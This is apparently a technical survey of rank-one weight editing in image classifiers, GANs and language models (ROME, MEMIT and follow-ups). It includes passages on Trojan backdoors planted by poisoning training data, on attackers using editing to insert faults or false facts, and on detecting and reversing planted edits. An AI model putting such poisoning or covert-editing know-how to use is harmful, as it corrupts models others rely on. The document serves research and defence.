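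Even with the variety that style mixing adds, the methods that train a GAN on a few pictures still scored between 0.42 and 0.49 on the unaltered parts of cats, because their objective never pairs a warped picture with its original.

None of these experiments tests the 2020 directions, since the rank-50 edits used learned directions instead. They do suggest that the fine-tuning baselines in the 2020 tables could have been stronger. StyleGAN2 can change a face's colouring through style mixing, and a pasted smile should still fit the face afterwards. A fairer comparison would have trained all the weights on many such variants, with a penalty for other changes. The 2020 method would probably still have been faster.

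## Changing what an image classifier relies on

An image classifier can learn unintended rules. If most training photographs of cows show pasture, the network may use grass as a sign of a cow and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The usual remedy is to collect photographs of cows in other places and train the network further. Santurkar and colleagues adapted the 2020 method so that a user could change such a rule with one altered photograph.

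The values for editing a classifier come from a photograph, because a classifier doesn't generate objects that the user could copy. Suppose a classifier recognises cars with ordinary wheels but often fails when the wheels are wooden. The user takes a photograph $x$ of a car with ordinary wheels, makes a copy $x'$ with wooden wheels, and marks where the wheels are. The keys are the features entering the chosen layer at the wheels when the network runs on $x'$. The values are the features leaving that layer at the same places when the network runs on $x$. After the edit, the layer should give wooden wheels the output it used to give ordinary ones, and the later layers process that output as before.

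The classifier edit maps an unfamiliar key to a value the layer already produces, whereas the hat edit mapped a familiar key, the horse's head, to a value that key had never had.

The rest of the method, including the update direction and the search for a rank-one change, is nearly the same as in Bau et al. (2020). An edit takes a little over a minute on one GPU.

The loss compares features with features, so no step uses the label "car". The edit should therefore also help the classifier recognize scooters and trucks with wooden wheels. Fine-tuning on $x'$ with the label "car" can reduce its loss more easily by making "car" a more likely prediction for every image.

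### Snowy roads and a paper label

The first test used VGG16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Santurkar and colleagues took a picture of a police van, replaced the road with snow texture by hand, and edited the last convolutional layer so that snowy road produced the features of ordinary road. They then tested the network on about 130 Flickr photographs of school buses, fire trucks, motor scooters and four other classes on snowy roads. The edit lowered the error rate in several classes, while fine-tuning on the same police van example didn't help.

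An edit that makes snow look like road to the classifier could harm classes such as "ski". A segmentation network found snow in 246 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, and accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05% after the edit, a net loss of three images. This suggests that the edit does little harm to snow scenes in general, but it doesn't rule out serious damage to one or two classes that depend on snow.

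The second test used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best, but this means that text in the picture can easily cause errors. For example, CLIP classifies a teapot as an iPod if a piece of paper reading "iPod" is stuck to it. Santurkar and colleagues photographed six household objects with this label and edited the network so that the text "iPod" produced the features of a blank patch. One example was enough to fix every error, whether it was a real photograph of a labelled teapot or a picture of a can opener with the word typed onto it.

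Fine-tuning the edited layer and all later layers also fixed most of these errors, but the network then misclassified other pictures as teapots and became worse at recognising real iPods.

The test was very small, with only six objects and one word, and one of the objects, a teapot, was also a training example. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes a larger test, with 180 images and words such as "taxi" and "twitter". Switching off selected components of another CLIP network raised accuracy on real photographs with misleading labels from 54% to 86%. This method is different, but the result suggests that a perfect score would be hard to repeat on a more varied test.

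### A test suite made from ordinary photographs

To test many more edits, Santurkar and colleagues generated altered pictures automatically. A segmentation network found a concept, such as grass or a wheel, in photographs, and a style-transfer network repainted just that region to look like snow, wood, graffiti or one of five other styles. They tested the edits on VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet or Places-365, a data set of scenes.

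Each test case is a pair such as "wheel" and "wooden". The examples for the edit all come from one randomly chosen class, and the other altered pictures, from every class, are used to choose settings and to test. Santurkar and colleagues kept only concepts whose alteration reduced accuracy by at least 15% in at least three classes. They also removed by hand cases that a network could not be expected to get right, such as telling a terrier from a poodle after a program has repainted the dog.

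The measure of success is the share of errors corrected:

$$\text{errors corrected} = \frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}},$$

where $N$ is the number of altered pictures that the network gets wrong. It counts only pictures that the network classified correctly before the alteration, because the edit can't be expected to fix other mistakes. If repainting causes 40 errors and the edit leaves 30, the score is 25%. If the edit leaves 50, the score is −25%.

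Edits made with only three examples reduced errors in classes that were not in the examples, often by more than 20 percentage points. They also worked on wood textures that differed from the one in the examples. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class the examples came from but usually added errors in other classes, and using more examples often added even more. In these results, each method could lower overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points.

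The comparison with fine-tuning changes two things at once, since fine-tuning uses class labels instead of features and has no limit on rank. In Santurkar and colleagues' ablation, edits without the rank limit corrected far fewer errors, which shows that the limit matters. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite with 136 concept-style pairs and tested a low-rank change whose directions were learned in training, without using $C$. They concluded that much of the method's effectiveness comes from the low rank alone.

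This is some evidence against $C^{-1}$ being the main reason the edits work, but it doesn't cover the most impressive part of the 2021 results, transfer between classes. Brown and colleagues took their examples from many classes at once, so they didn't test whether an edit learned from cars also works on scooters.

Edited networks were less accurate than the originals on ImageNet pictures degraded by blur, noise or artificial weather. The rank-one method reduced accuracy less than training all of a layer's weights toward the same target features, as one would hope from a more restricted change.

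### Fitting the whole picture

The search in Bau et al. (2020) fits only the marked parts of an image, but Santurkar and colleagues corrected more classifier errors when they fitted the whole image. They suggest that fitting the whole image helps preserve the old associations, and a short calculation shows how it could.

Away from the wheels, $x$ and $x'$ have the same pixels. If the key $k$ at such a place is also the same in both, its target is the layer's old output, $W_0k$. For a linear layer, the error there after a rank-one edit is

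$$\lVert W_0k - (W_0 + \Lambda d^T)k \rVert = \lVert\Lambda\rVert\,|d^Tk|,$$

which is exactly the unwanted change in the output. Fitting the whole picture therefore adds the penalty that the 2020 search lacks, at least for the kinds of key that occur in the example.

If that is the reason, choosing a good direction $d$ doesn't protect the other outputs well enough by itself, and the original recipe would probably benefit from an explicit penalty too. But there are other possible reasons. For example, each feature vector in a late layer draws on a large part of the picture, so wooden wheels also alter the features of the door above them. Those features stay wrong unless the fit covers the whole picture rather than only the wheels.

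The ablation may also have changed the direction $d$. In Santurkar and colleagues' description of the method, the same set of locations determines both the loss and $d$, so without a mask, $d$ would come from every key in the altered image. An experiment that kept $d$ fixed and changed only the loss would separate these explanations.

The snow and iPod edits both used the whole-picture version, so their success is evidence for that modified method. We don't know how well the 2020 version would have done.

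### Someone has to know what to edit

Someone using the method has to know which concept is causing trouble, and the repainted pictures can help find it. When Santurkar and colleagues repainted grass, VGG16's accuracy fell by 25% on croquet balls and not at all on collies. They also found that the class "groom" depended on the presence of a dress. These dependencies vary between networks, so a list made for one can't be reused for another. Repainting trees lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30%, but lowered VGG16's by less than 5%.

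Such a list doesn't show which dependencies are faults. Grass, for example, is a reasonable clue that an image contains a croquet ball. Santurkar and colleagues warn that mapping snow to road would be a poor edit if some classes can't be recognised without snow.

They also warn that an attacker could use the same tool to insert a fault, such as one that affects only a particular group of people. Since an edit takes one altered photograph and about a minute of computing, adding a fault would be as easy as removing one.

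### Choosing the layer

Yang and colleagues estimate the best layer from one pair of pictures, an altered picture $\tilde{x}$ and its clean version $x$, rather than finding it by trial.

They begin with the difference between the network's outputs for the two pictures. A technique called integrated gradients divides this difference among the features of each layer $l$:

$$M_i^l = \bigl(f_l(x)_i - f_l(\tilde{x})_i\bigr)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial f_{l,i}}\,d\alpha.$$

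The first factor is how much feature $i$ differs between the two pictures. The second is how strongly the output depends on that feature, averaged over blends of the pictures as $\alpha$ goes from 0 (altered) to 1 (clean). Yang and colleagues then combine these contributions with the edit's direction and score the layer by the size of $M^l(C^{-1}k_*)^T$. The program edits the layer with the highest score, rescores every layer, and repeats until the gap between the two outputs is small enough or the loss of accuracy exceeds a set limit.

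The justification is that layers are comparable because the contributions in each add up to the same total. The totals are exactly equal only if each layer's features change along a straight line as one picture blends into the other, which they generally don't. The score also depends on the scale of a layer's features. Doubling the features and halving the next weights doesn't change the network's outputs, but it halves $C^{-1}k_*$.

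So the score is a heuristic, but it identified the best layer in nine of the 12 networks in which Yang and colleagues tested it by editing each layer separately. Each network had 8 to 16 candidate layers. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) takes another approach to the same problem and trains a program on many editing tasks to choose where to edit.

The main experiments concern Trojans, faults that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. Yang and colleagues blended a Firefox logo into 1% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and gave them all the same false label. They did the same with 0.1% of ImageNet's pictures. The trained networks then assigned most pictures containing the logo to the false class. The table shows how often that still happened after each repair:

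| Method | Clean pictures used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Logo succeeds | ImageNet accuracy | Logo succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning the last convolution | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rank-one edit, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rank-one edits, chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
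| Rank-one edits, chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

Most of the improvement over fine-tuning comes from the rank-one edit itself, even when the layer is fixed. Choosing the layer adds less, and on ImageNet with one clean picture it lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points. It mattered more with a different logo, cutting the success rate on ImageNet from 15.24% to 6.15% and slightly improving accuracy.

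A more practical test used photographs from ISIC, a collection of skin lesion images. Some pictures of benign lesions include a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and the classifier had learned to use the patch as a sign that the lesion was benign. It was right on 87.5% of the test pictures with patches and 61.5% of those without. Yang and colleagues covered the patches in ten pictures with skin copied from elsewhere in the same photograph, then used the original and covered versions as pairs for the edit. After the edit, accuracy was 62.5% on pictures with patches and 61.0% on those without.

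The edit almost completely removed the classifier's reliance on the patches, but it didn't make the classifier any better at judging lesions. Its accuracy on pictures with patches fell to the level it had on all the others. That is still an improvement for a doctor, because the earlier accuracy was misleading.

### Changing a single weight

Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, remove shortcuts by changing one weight per class in the last layer. Changing one entry of a matrix is also a rank-one update, with a single channel as its direction, but their method doesn't use $C$ or treat the weights as an associative memory.

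One of their data sets is Waterbirds, in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can do well on average by looking at the background, so the usual measure is its accuracy on the group it classifies worst, such as waterbirds on land.

To find which weight to change, Hakemi and colleagues copy the network and retrain only the copy's last layer to recognise the background instead of the bird. They then score each connection in that layer. A high score requires strong activity and large gradients for the background class, and the score also favours connections whose activity is concentrated in few classes. They change the weight in the original network that corresponds to the highest-scoring connection.

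If a class has weights $w$ and the chosen weight is $w_j$, the replacement is

$$w_j' = r\left(-\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2 - w_j^2 + 1}{w_j}\right) + (1-r)\,w_j.$$

At $r=0$ nothing changes, and at $r=1$ the plane that describes the class's score is perpendicular to the old one. If the weights are $(2,1)$ and the first is chosen, the fraction is $-(5-4+1)/2 = -1$, and setting $r=0.13$ lowers that weight from 2 to 1.61.

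The best setting was 13% for Waterbirds and 65% for CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, so the planes never became perpendicular. In practice, the method lowers one well-chosen weight by an adjustable amount, and the geometry doesn't explain why a particular amount works.

In a ResNet-50, accuracy on the worst group rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men, it rose from 48.8% to 84.9%. On MetaShift, where cats and dogs appear in different surroundings in training and testing, it rose from 62.1% to 78.3%. Several methods that retrain the network did better on CelebA, but none did on the other two datasets.

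Hakemi and colleagues need group labels to choose $r$, although they list their method as needing none. They search for the point where the worst group stops improving or another group becomes the worst, which requires knowing which group each test picture belongs to.

Yang and colleagues also tested their edits on Waterbirds, where they raised a ResNet-34's worst-group accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18%. This result isn't comparable with Hakemi and colleagues' 93.2%. Group DRO, a standard method that trains for the worst group, scored 91.4% in Hakemi and colleagues' table but only 63.60% in Yang and colleagues', which suggests that the training set-ups differed a great deal and that Yang and colleagues' version of Group DRO was a weak baseline.

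Changing a single weight can't remove a shortcut that shares features with something useful. Hakemi and colleagues trained a network to separate odd from even digits, then tried to make it forget one digit at a time. This worked for every digit except 3, probably because an 8 contains nearly all the features of a 3. They also needed a larger change for CelebA, where the features for gender and hair colour overlap more than those for birds and backgrounds.

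### Edits written by language models

Language models can now edit classifiers without a fixed formula. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) gave five language models tools for reading activations and changing weights, but no gradients and no view of the pictures. A typical task was to make a Waterbirds classifier assign one bird species to the other class. The net score is the share of targeted test pictures that changed as requested, minus the share of other pictures that the edit disturbed. On ordinary networks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Claude Opus 5.5 0.60.

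Claude nearly always arrived at a rank-one change to the last layer. It looked for the features that differed most between the concept's pictures and the others, and typically changed the weights of 11 to 64 of them. This resembles the 2020 method without $C$, because the direction comes from a difference between average features and does not account for how the features vary together.

These edits lowered the networks' overall accuracy by 3 to 4 points, far more than the 0.25 points that Santurkar and colleagues allowed. The tasks are too different to attribute the larger drop to the missing $C$, but giving the agents $C$ would be an easy experiment. Ropinski and Kranz instead changed the networks by simulating edits during training, so that later edits would work better. This raised the average scores to 0.74 and 0.72, mostly through large gains on the tasks that had been hardest.

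In *WeightCode*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude write a program that computes the weight change, so that the edit can be reused. Four such programs made an ImageNet classifier more accurate on noisy or low-contrast pictures, with net gains of 8.84 to 17.62 points after counting any change in accuracy on clean pictures. The programs beat the best of eight fine-tuning methods that used the same examples.

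Li and colleagues then took ten programs written for small vision transformers and ran them on five other networks of the same design, each trained separately. The programs kept 83% to 110% of their original gains on average, while copying the finished weight changes achieved almost nothing. Copying a rank-one edit to another network should be similarly ineffective, because $C$ and $k_*$ depend on how each network arranges its features. To fix snowy roads in a second classifier, someone can reuse the altered photograph of the police van but has to compute the edit again.

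## Editing facts in language models

Language models also contain associations that someone might want to change, such as the link between the Space Needle and Seattle. Meng and colleagues adapted the 2020 method to change single facts in these models and called it Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They meant it as a tool for studying how models store facts, not for making practical updates.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector. A stack of layers updates these vectors, and the final vector at the last token determines the probability of each possible next token. GPT-2 XL, the main model in Meng and colleagues' experiments, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights.

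Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so for layer $l$

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $a^l$ comes from attention and $m^l$ from the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

The MLP multiplies its input $x$ by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by another matrix:

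$$m = W\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as the memory. The key is $k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$, which has 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL, and the value is $m$, which has 1,600. The nonlinear function acts before the memory, so the layer returns exactly $Wk$. The formula for $\Lambda$ from the derivation therefore applies unchanged, and ROME doesn't need the numerical search that StyleGAN2's normalisation required.

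### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Suppose we want GPT-2 XL to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". ROME edits only the MLP in layer 18, using the key at the last token of the subject's name. Meng and colleagues chose this layer and token by causal tracing, which measures which internal states most affect the model's output when it completes a factual statement.

The key at "Needle" depends on the words before it, because attention in GPT-2 passes information only from earlier words to later ones. To avoid tying the edit to one context, the program puts each of 20 short random texts in front of "Space Needle" and averages the resulting keys to get $k_*$. Leaving out the random texts lowered ROME's overall score on the main test from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100.

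The new value is harder to get. A user of the 2020 interface could copy a hat from another picture, but there is nothing to copy for "is in Paris". The program instead uses gradient descent to look for a vector $z$ that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at "Needle". It minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{Paris}\mid x_j + p)\;+\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\Vert\,P(\cdot\mid p')\bigr).$$

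Here $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, $x_j$ is a random text, $p$ is the prompt about the location, and $p'$ is "The Space Needle is a". The second term, with weight $\beta$, measures how much the model's predictions after $p'$ have changed. It discourages values of $z$ that make the model describe the Space Needle as something other than a tower.

This penalty matters because the model computes the key before it reaches the question. If a prompt starts with "The Space Needle", the layer returns the same value at "Needle" whether the question is about the tower's location, height or architect. The new value has to change one of these answers and leave the others unchanged, but the penalty is measured on only one other prompt.

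Once it has $k_*$ and $v_*$, the program computes $C$ from keys collected on Wikipedia text and adds $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$ to $W$. The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics processor. Meng and colleagues report a sample of 100,000 keys, while Gupta, Lu and colleagues described 44 million per layer as usual. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the smaller one is a count of text passages rather than keys.

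The theory of associative memory explains only the last step. The search for $v_*$ runs through all the later layers of the network and would find a value that produces "Paris" even if layer 18 had never stored anything about the Space Needle.

### Testing edits with false facts

An existing test, zsRE, measures whether an editor can teach a model true facts. ROME succeeded on 99.8% of them. zsRE also checks for side effects by asking questions about randomly chosen unrelated facts, but this check hardly distinguishes good editors from bad ones. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly before editing, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with any of the editors compared.

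Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements. One is that Gazi University has its headquarters in Glasgow, when they are in Ankara. Each statement comes with two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects. For Gazi University, these subjects are other organisations based in Ankara.

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The paraphrase score applies the same test to the rewordings. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbouring prompts for which the true answer is still the more probable of the two. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three, which a low value in any of them pulls down sharply. These are the results for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL:

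| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.5 | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 65.1 | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the new answer to many neighbours. Constrained fine-tuning, which limits how far each weight can move, protected neighbours better but often failed when the wording changed. MEND, which uses a second network trained in advance to predict the weight change, had both problems. ROME lost only 2.7 points on neighbours. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, ROME scored 99.9% on the edited facts, 99.1% on reworded prompts and 78.9% on neighbours, compared with 83.0% on neighbours before editing.

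The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of $C^{-1}$. ROME's search for a value uses 20 random contexts and a penalty for changing how the model describes the subject, whereas the fine-tuning baselines train on the bare statement. Some of ROME's advantage on reworded statements could come from those contexts. Fine-tuning with the same contexts and penalty would be a fairer comparison.

CounterFact's rewordings also all keep the subject's name, which makes them an easier test than they seem. "Gazi University is headquartered in" produces nearly the same key as the original prompt. A high paraphrase score therefore shows that the edit works in new sentences, but not that it works when the university is described without its name.

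Some edits had consequences beyond the stated fact. After an edit that put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-2 XL wrote that it stood across from St. Peter's Basilica. After one that put Liberty Island in Scotland, it placed the island near Loch Lomond. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, one generated text described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The penalty on $p'$ is supposed to prevent this kind of drift.

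Fifteen volunteers compared texts produced by ROME and by constrained fine-tuning after 50 of the edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times as likely to rate the fine-tuned model's text as more fluent. An automatic measure of repetition had shown almost no difference between the two methods, so it evidently did not capture the difference in fluency that the volunteers noticed.

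Edits also work in only one direction. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the". ROME takes its key from the token "Needle", so the edit changes what the layer returns at that token, which this prompt doesn't contain. Changing both statements takes two edits.

### Storing thousands of facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage the model. On GPT-J it worked well for ten edits in a row, but its results were deteriorating by the 32nd. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* introduced MEMIT, which computes the weight change for a batch of facts together.

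Let $K_0$ and $V_0$ contain the old keys and values, and $K_1$ and $V_1$ the new ones. ROME requires the new value to come out exactly, but MEMIT minimises the total error on both lists:

$$\lVert WK_0 - V_0\rVert^2 + \lVert WK_1 - V_1\rVert^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares on a longer list, so the solution $W_1$ satisfies the normal equation for all the pairs:

$$W_1\,(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = V_0K_0^T + V_1K_1^T.$$

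Write $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta$ and subtract the equation that the original weights satisfy, $W_0K_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$. The old values drop out, as they did for a single edit:

$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = (V_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^T.$$

Let $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$, whose columns are the residuals of the new facts, and let $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$. Then

$$\Delta = RK_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}.$$

The product $RK_1^T$ sums each residual times its key, which is how Anderson's 1972 memory would store the corrections. The inverse adjusts for overlap between the new keys and the old ones, and among the new keys themselves. The rank of the change is at most the number of new facts.

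For example, we can ask the three-key memory from the derivation to raise its output for $(1,0)$ from 1 to 3 and to keep its output for $(0,1)$ at 0. Then $R = (2,0)$, $K_1$ is the identity matrix, and

$$\Delta = (2,0)\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = (0.75,\,-0.25).$$

The outputs become 1.75 and −0.25, so neither exactly matches the requested value. The output for the remaining key, $(1,1)$, rises from 1 to 1.5. If we multiply $C_0$ by 0.1, so that the old memories count a tenth as much, the first two outputs become 2.68 and −0.14, much closer to the requested values, but the output for $(1,1)$ rises to 2.54.

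An editor has to choose this weight, λ, because nobody knows how many key-value pairs the model stored in training. MEMIT sets $C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$, where the average is over keys from Wikipedia text and $\lambda$ is 15,000 for GPT-J. In tests, raising $\lambda$ better preserved neighbouring facts and fluency but made the edits less effective, both on the original prompts and on rewordings of them. The overall score was highest when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

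The formula implies that when a layer is edited to store a single new fact, it produces a fraction $h/(\lambda + h)$ of the requested change (the residual), where $h$ is the leverage of the fact's key, measured with the average $\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 dimensions, and their average leverage equals that number. With $\lambda = 15{,}000$, an edit to a typical key would therefore produce only about 52% of the requested change.

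### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), which it can do because each MLP adds its output to the residual stream. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find a vector $z_i$. Replacing the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 8 with $z_i$ would make the model give the new answer.

The program then works upward from layer 3. At layer $l$, it asks the MLP to supply a share of the change still needed at the top layer, $L = 8$:

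$$r_i^{\,l} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L - l + 1}.$$

Layer 3 gets a sixth of the change, layer 4 gets a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 gets the rest. After editing each layer, the program runs the model again, because the edit alters the keys that reach the later layers and the remaining distance to $z_i$.

Splitting the change across layers keeps each weight update small and lets later layers make up for earlier shortfalls. If every layer delivered 52% of its share, six layers would together cover about 79% of the distance, ignoring how the edits affect one another. This may be one reason why editing more layers improved efficacy in the researchers' tests. The paraphrase and neighbourhood scores improved as well.

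The main test inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J. MEMIT, MEND and fine-tuning handled them as a batch, and ROME made the edits one after another:

| Method | Overall | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.4 | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4% | 77.0% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7% | 18.5% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
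| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Every measure here compares the probabilities of two answers, so random guessing would score 50% on each. By that standard ROME failed completely, because after 10,000 edits the model's preferences on these prompts were effectively random. Fine-tuning scored better but left a model that mostly repeated itself, and MEND changed almost nothing.

For small batches, ROME's edits held up better than MEMIT's when prompts were reworded, probably because ROME's hard constraint stores each value in full. Some kinds of fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, were also harder than others to edit with MEMIT.

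MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits, mostly because the program searched for the vectors $z_i$ one at a time. These searches don't depend on each other and could run in parallel. ROME took 12.3 hours and can't save time this way, because each edit starts from the weights produced by the previous one.

Two smaller trials used true facts. In one, the researchers gave GPT-J the results of the US elections of November 2022 within days of the vote, and 94% of the edits still worked when the prompts were reworded. In the other, they stored the constellations of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy on those stars from 53% to 86%.

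### Models that aren't ordinary transformers

Mamba is a language model without attention or MLPs. Each of its blocks computes a vector $s$, which carries information from earlier tokens, and a gate $g$, which depends only on the current token. The block multiplies the two entry by entry and adds $W_o(s \odot g)$ to the residual stream. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME to $W_o$ and to the two matrices that feed $s$ and $g$.

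Editing any of the three matrices worked over a range of early and middle layers in tests with 2,000 CounterFact statements. Editing $W_o$ gave the best overall results. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers, and early-layer edits to the matrix feeding $s$ often failed when the statement was reworded.

ROME's transfer to Mamba shows that the method needs only a matrix, an input to serve as the key and a way to find a useful output by gradient descent. The explanation that came with ROME applies less well to Mamba. In transformers, the MLPs' outputs affect recall mainly at the subject's last token, but Sen Sharma and colleagues found no component of Mamba that specialises in that position.

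Masked diffusion language models write text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted MEMIT to two of these models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared them with ordinary transformers of similar size, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights, which makes these two especially comparable.

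The best place to edit was the same in both kinds of model: the early to middle MLPs at the subject's last token. Edits worked well on CounterFact, but about 98% of its new answers are a single token long for LLaDA. Park and Jo therefore tested 200 facts at each of four answer lengths. The table shows how often the edited model produced the new answer. The corrected columns use a repair that they devised after finding the cause of the problem:

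| Tokens in answer | Llama 3 | LLaDA | LLaDA, corrected | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Dream, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | | 100% | 97% | |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 87% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 76% | 97% | 47% | 90% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 34% | 80% |

The problem comes from the search for the new value. If the edit changes Lionel Messi's team to Inter Miami, the search looks for a value that makes the model predict "Inter" and "Miami" when both positions are blank. But when the model generates text, it fills in one word first and then predicts the other from a partly completed answer, a case the search didn't cover. Park and Jo tested this with LLaDA edits that gave the right prediction at every blank. Revealing one correct token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 33% to 53% of cases.

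Their correction includes randomly chosen, partly filled-in answers in the search and keeps the same formula for the weight change. It recovers most of the loss. The remaining gap might come from the key. These models use the words on both sides of each position, so filling in part of the answer can change the key at the end of "Messi", but the edit stores only the key computed with the whole answer blank.

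Even with the correction, LLaDA gave the new four-token answers to reworded prompts only 36% of the time.

### Moral judgements

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tested whether ROME could change a moral judgement. Ripa and Davies used GPT-4 to write more than 1,200 edits covering four ethical theories, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each edit consists of an action, a verb phrase and a judgement. For example, one edit changes what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity".

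ROME treats the action as the subject and takes its key from the action's last token. On GPT-2 XL, it produced the new judgement for the original sentence almost every time. Its score was 0.79 out of 1 when Ripa and Davies reworded the verb phrase, but 0.27 when they reworded the action, for example by replacing "cheating" with "committing academic dishonesty".

CounterFact's rewordings can't reveal this weakness. A new description of the action ends in different tokens and so produces a different key, and the edit applies to the new description only to the extent that the two whitened keys overlap. The problem is less visible with facts because people and buildings have fixed names, whereas an action can be described in many ways. MEMIT did no better with 300 edits at once, scoring 0.26. Llama 2, a larger model, scored 0.47 on a smaller set of 120 edits, compared with 0.30 for GPT-2 XL.

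LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains low-rank additions to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, scored 0.93 on reworded verbs and 0.86 on reworded actions. Ripa and Davies suggest that models may store moral reasoning less locally than facts. But a model that had only learned to output "creativity" more often would also score well on rewordings. Their check for side effects, which measures changes in word probabilities on other actions, gave scores close to zero for every method, so it was probably too insensitive to show whether this had happened.

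It's also unclear how many of these edits reversed a judgement already present in the model. For two of the four theories, the unedited GPT-2 XL assigned the conventional word barely more probability than the unconventional one. The tests measure only which word follows a phrase, and changing that is much easier than changing how a model reasons about right and wrong.

### Traces left in the weights

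An editing method that can correct a fact can also insert a false one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of editing in the weights, without prior knowledge of which fact was changed.

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_iv_i^T, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

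If the pieces of a matrix have sizes up to 5 and an edit adds one of size 50, the largest piece of the sum will be almost exactly the edit. ROME's edits can be this conspicuous because the edit that disturbs a layer's outputs least may still change its weights a lot, as in the three-key memory.

The largest piece of the edited matrix had a cosine similarity to ROME's weight change of 0.98 in GPT-2 XL, 0.77 in GPT-J, and 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest pieces.

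This suggests a simple way of undoing an edit, which is to delete the largest few pieces. Youssef and colleagues tried it on 310 ROME edits per model. The last two columns show how often the model still gave the planted answer, and how often its next token matched the one it had produced before the edit:

| Model | Pieces deleted | Planted answer remains | Original token returns |
|---|---|---|---|
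| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 1.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 2.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 6.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 13 | 26.1% | 62.9% |

Deleting these pieces apparently did little harm. After 15 were deleted, Llama 3 did as well on six standard language tests as it had with the edit in place.

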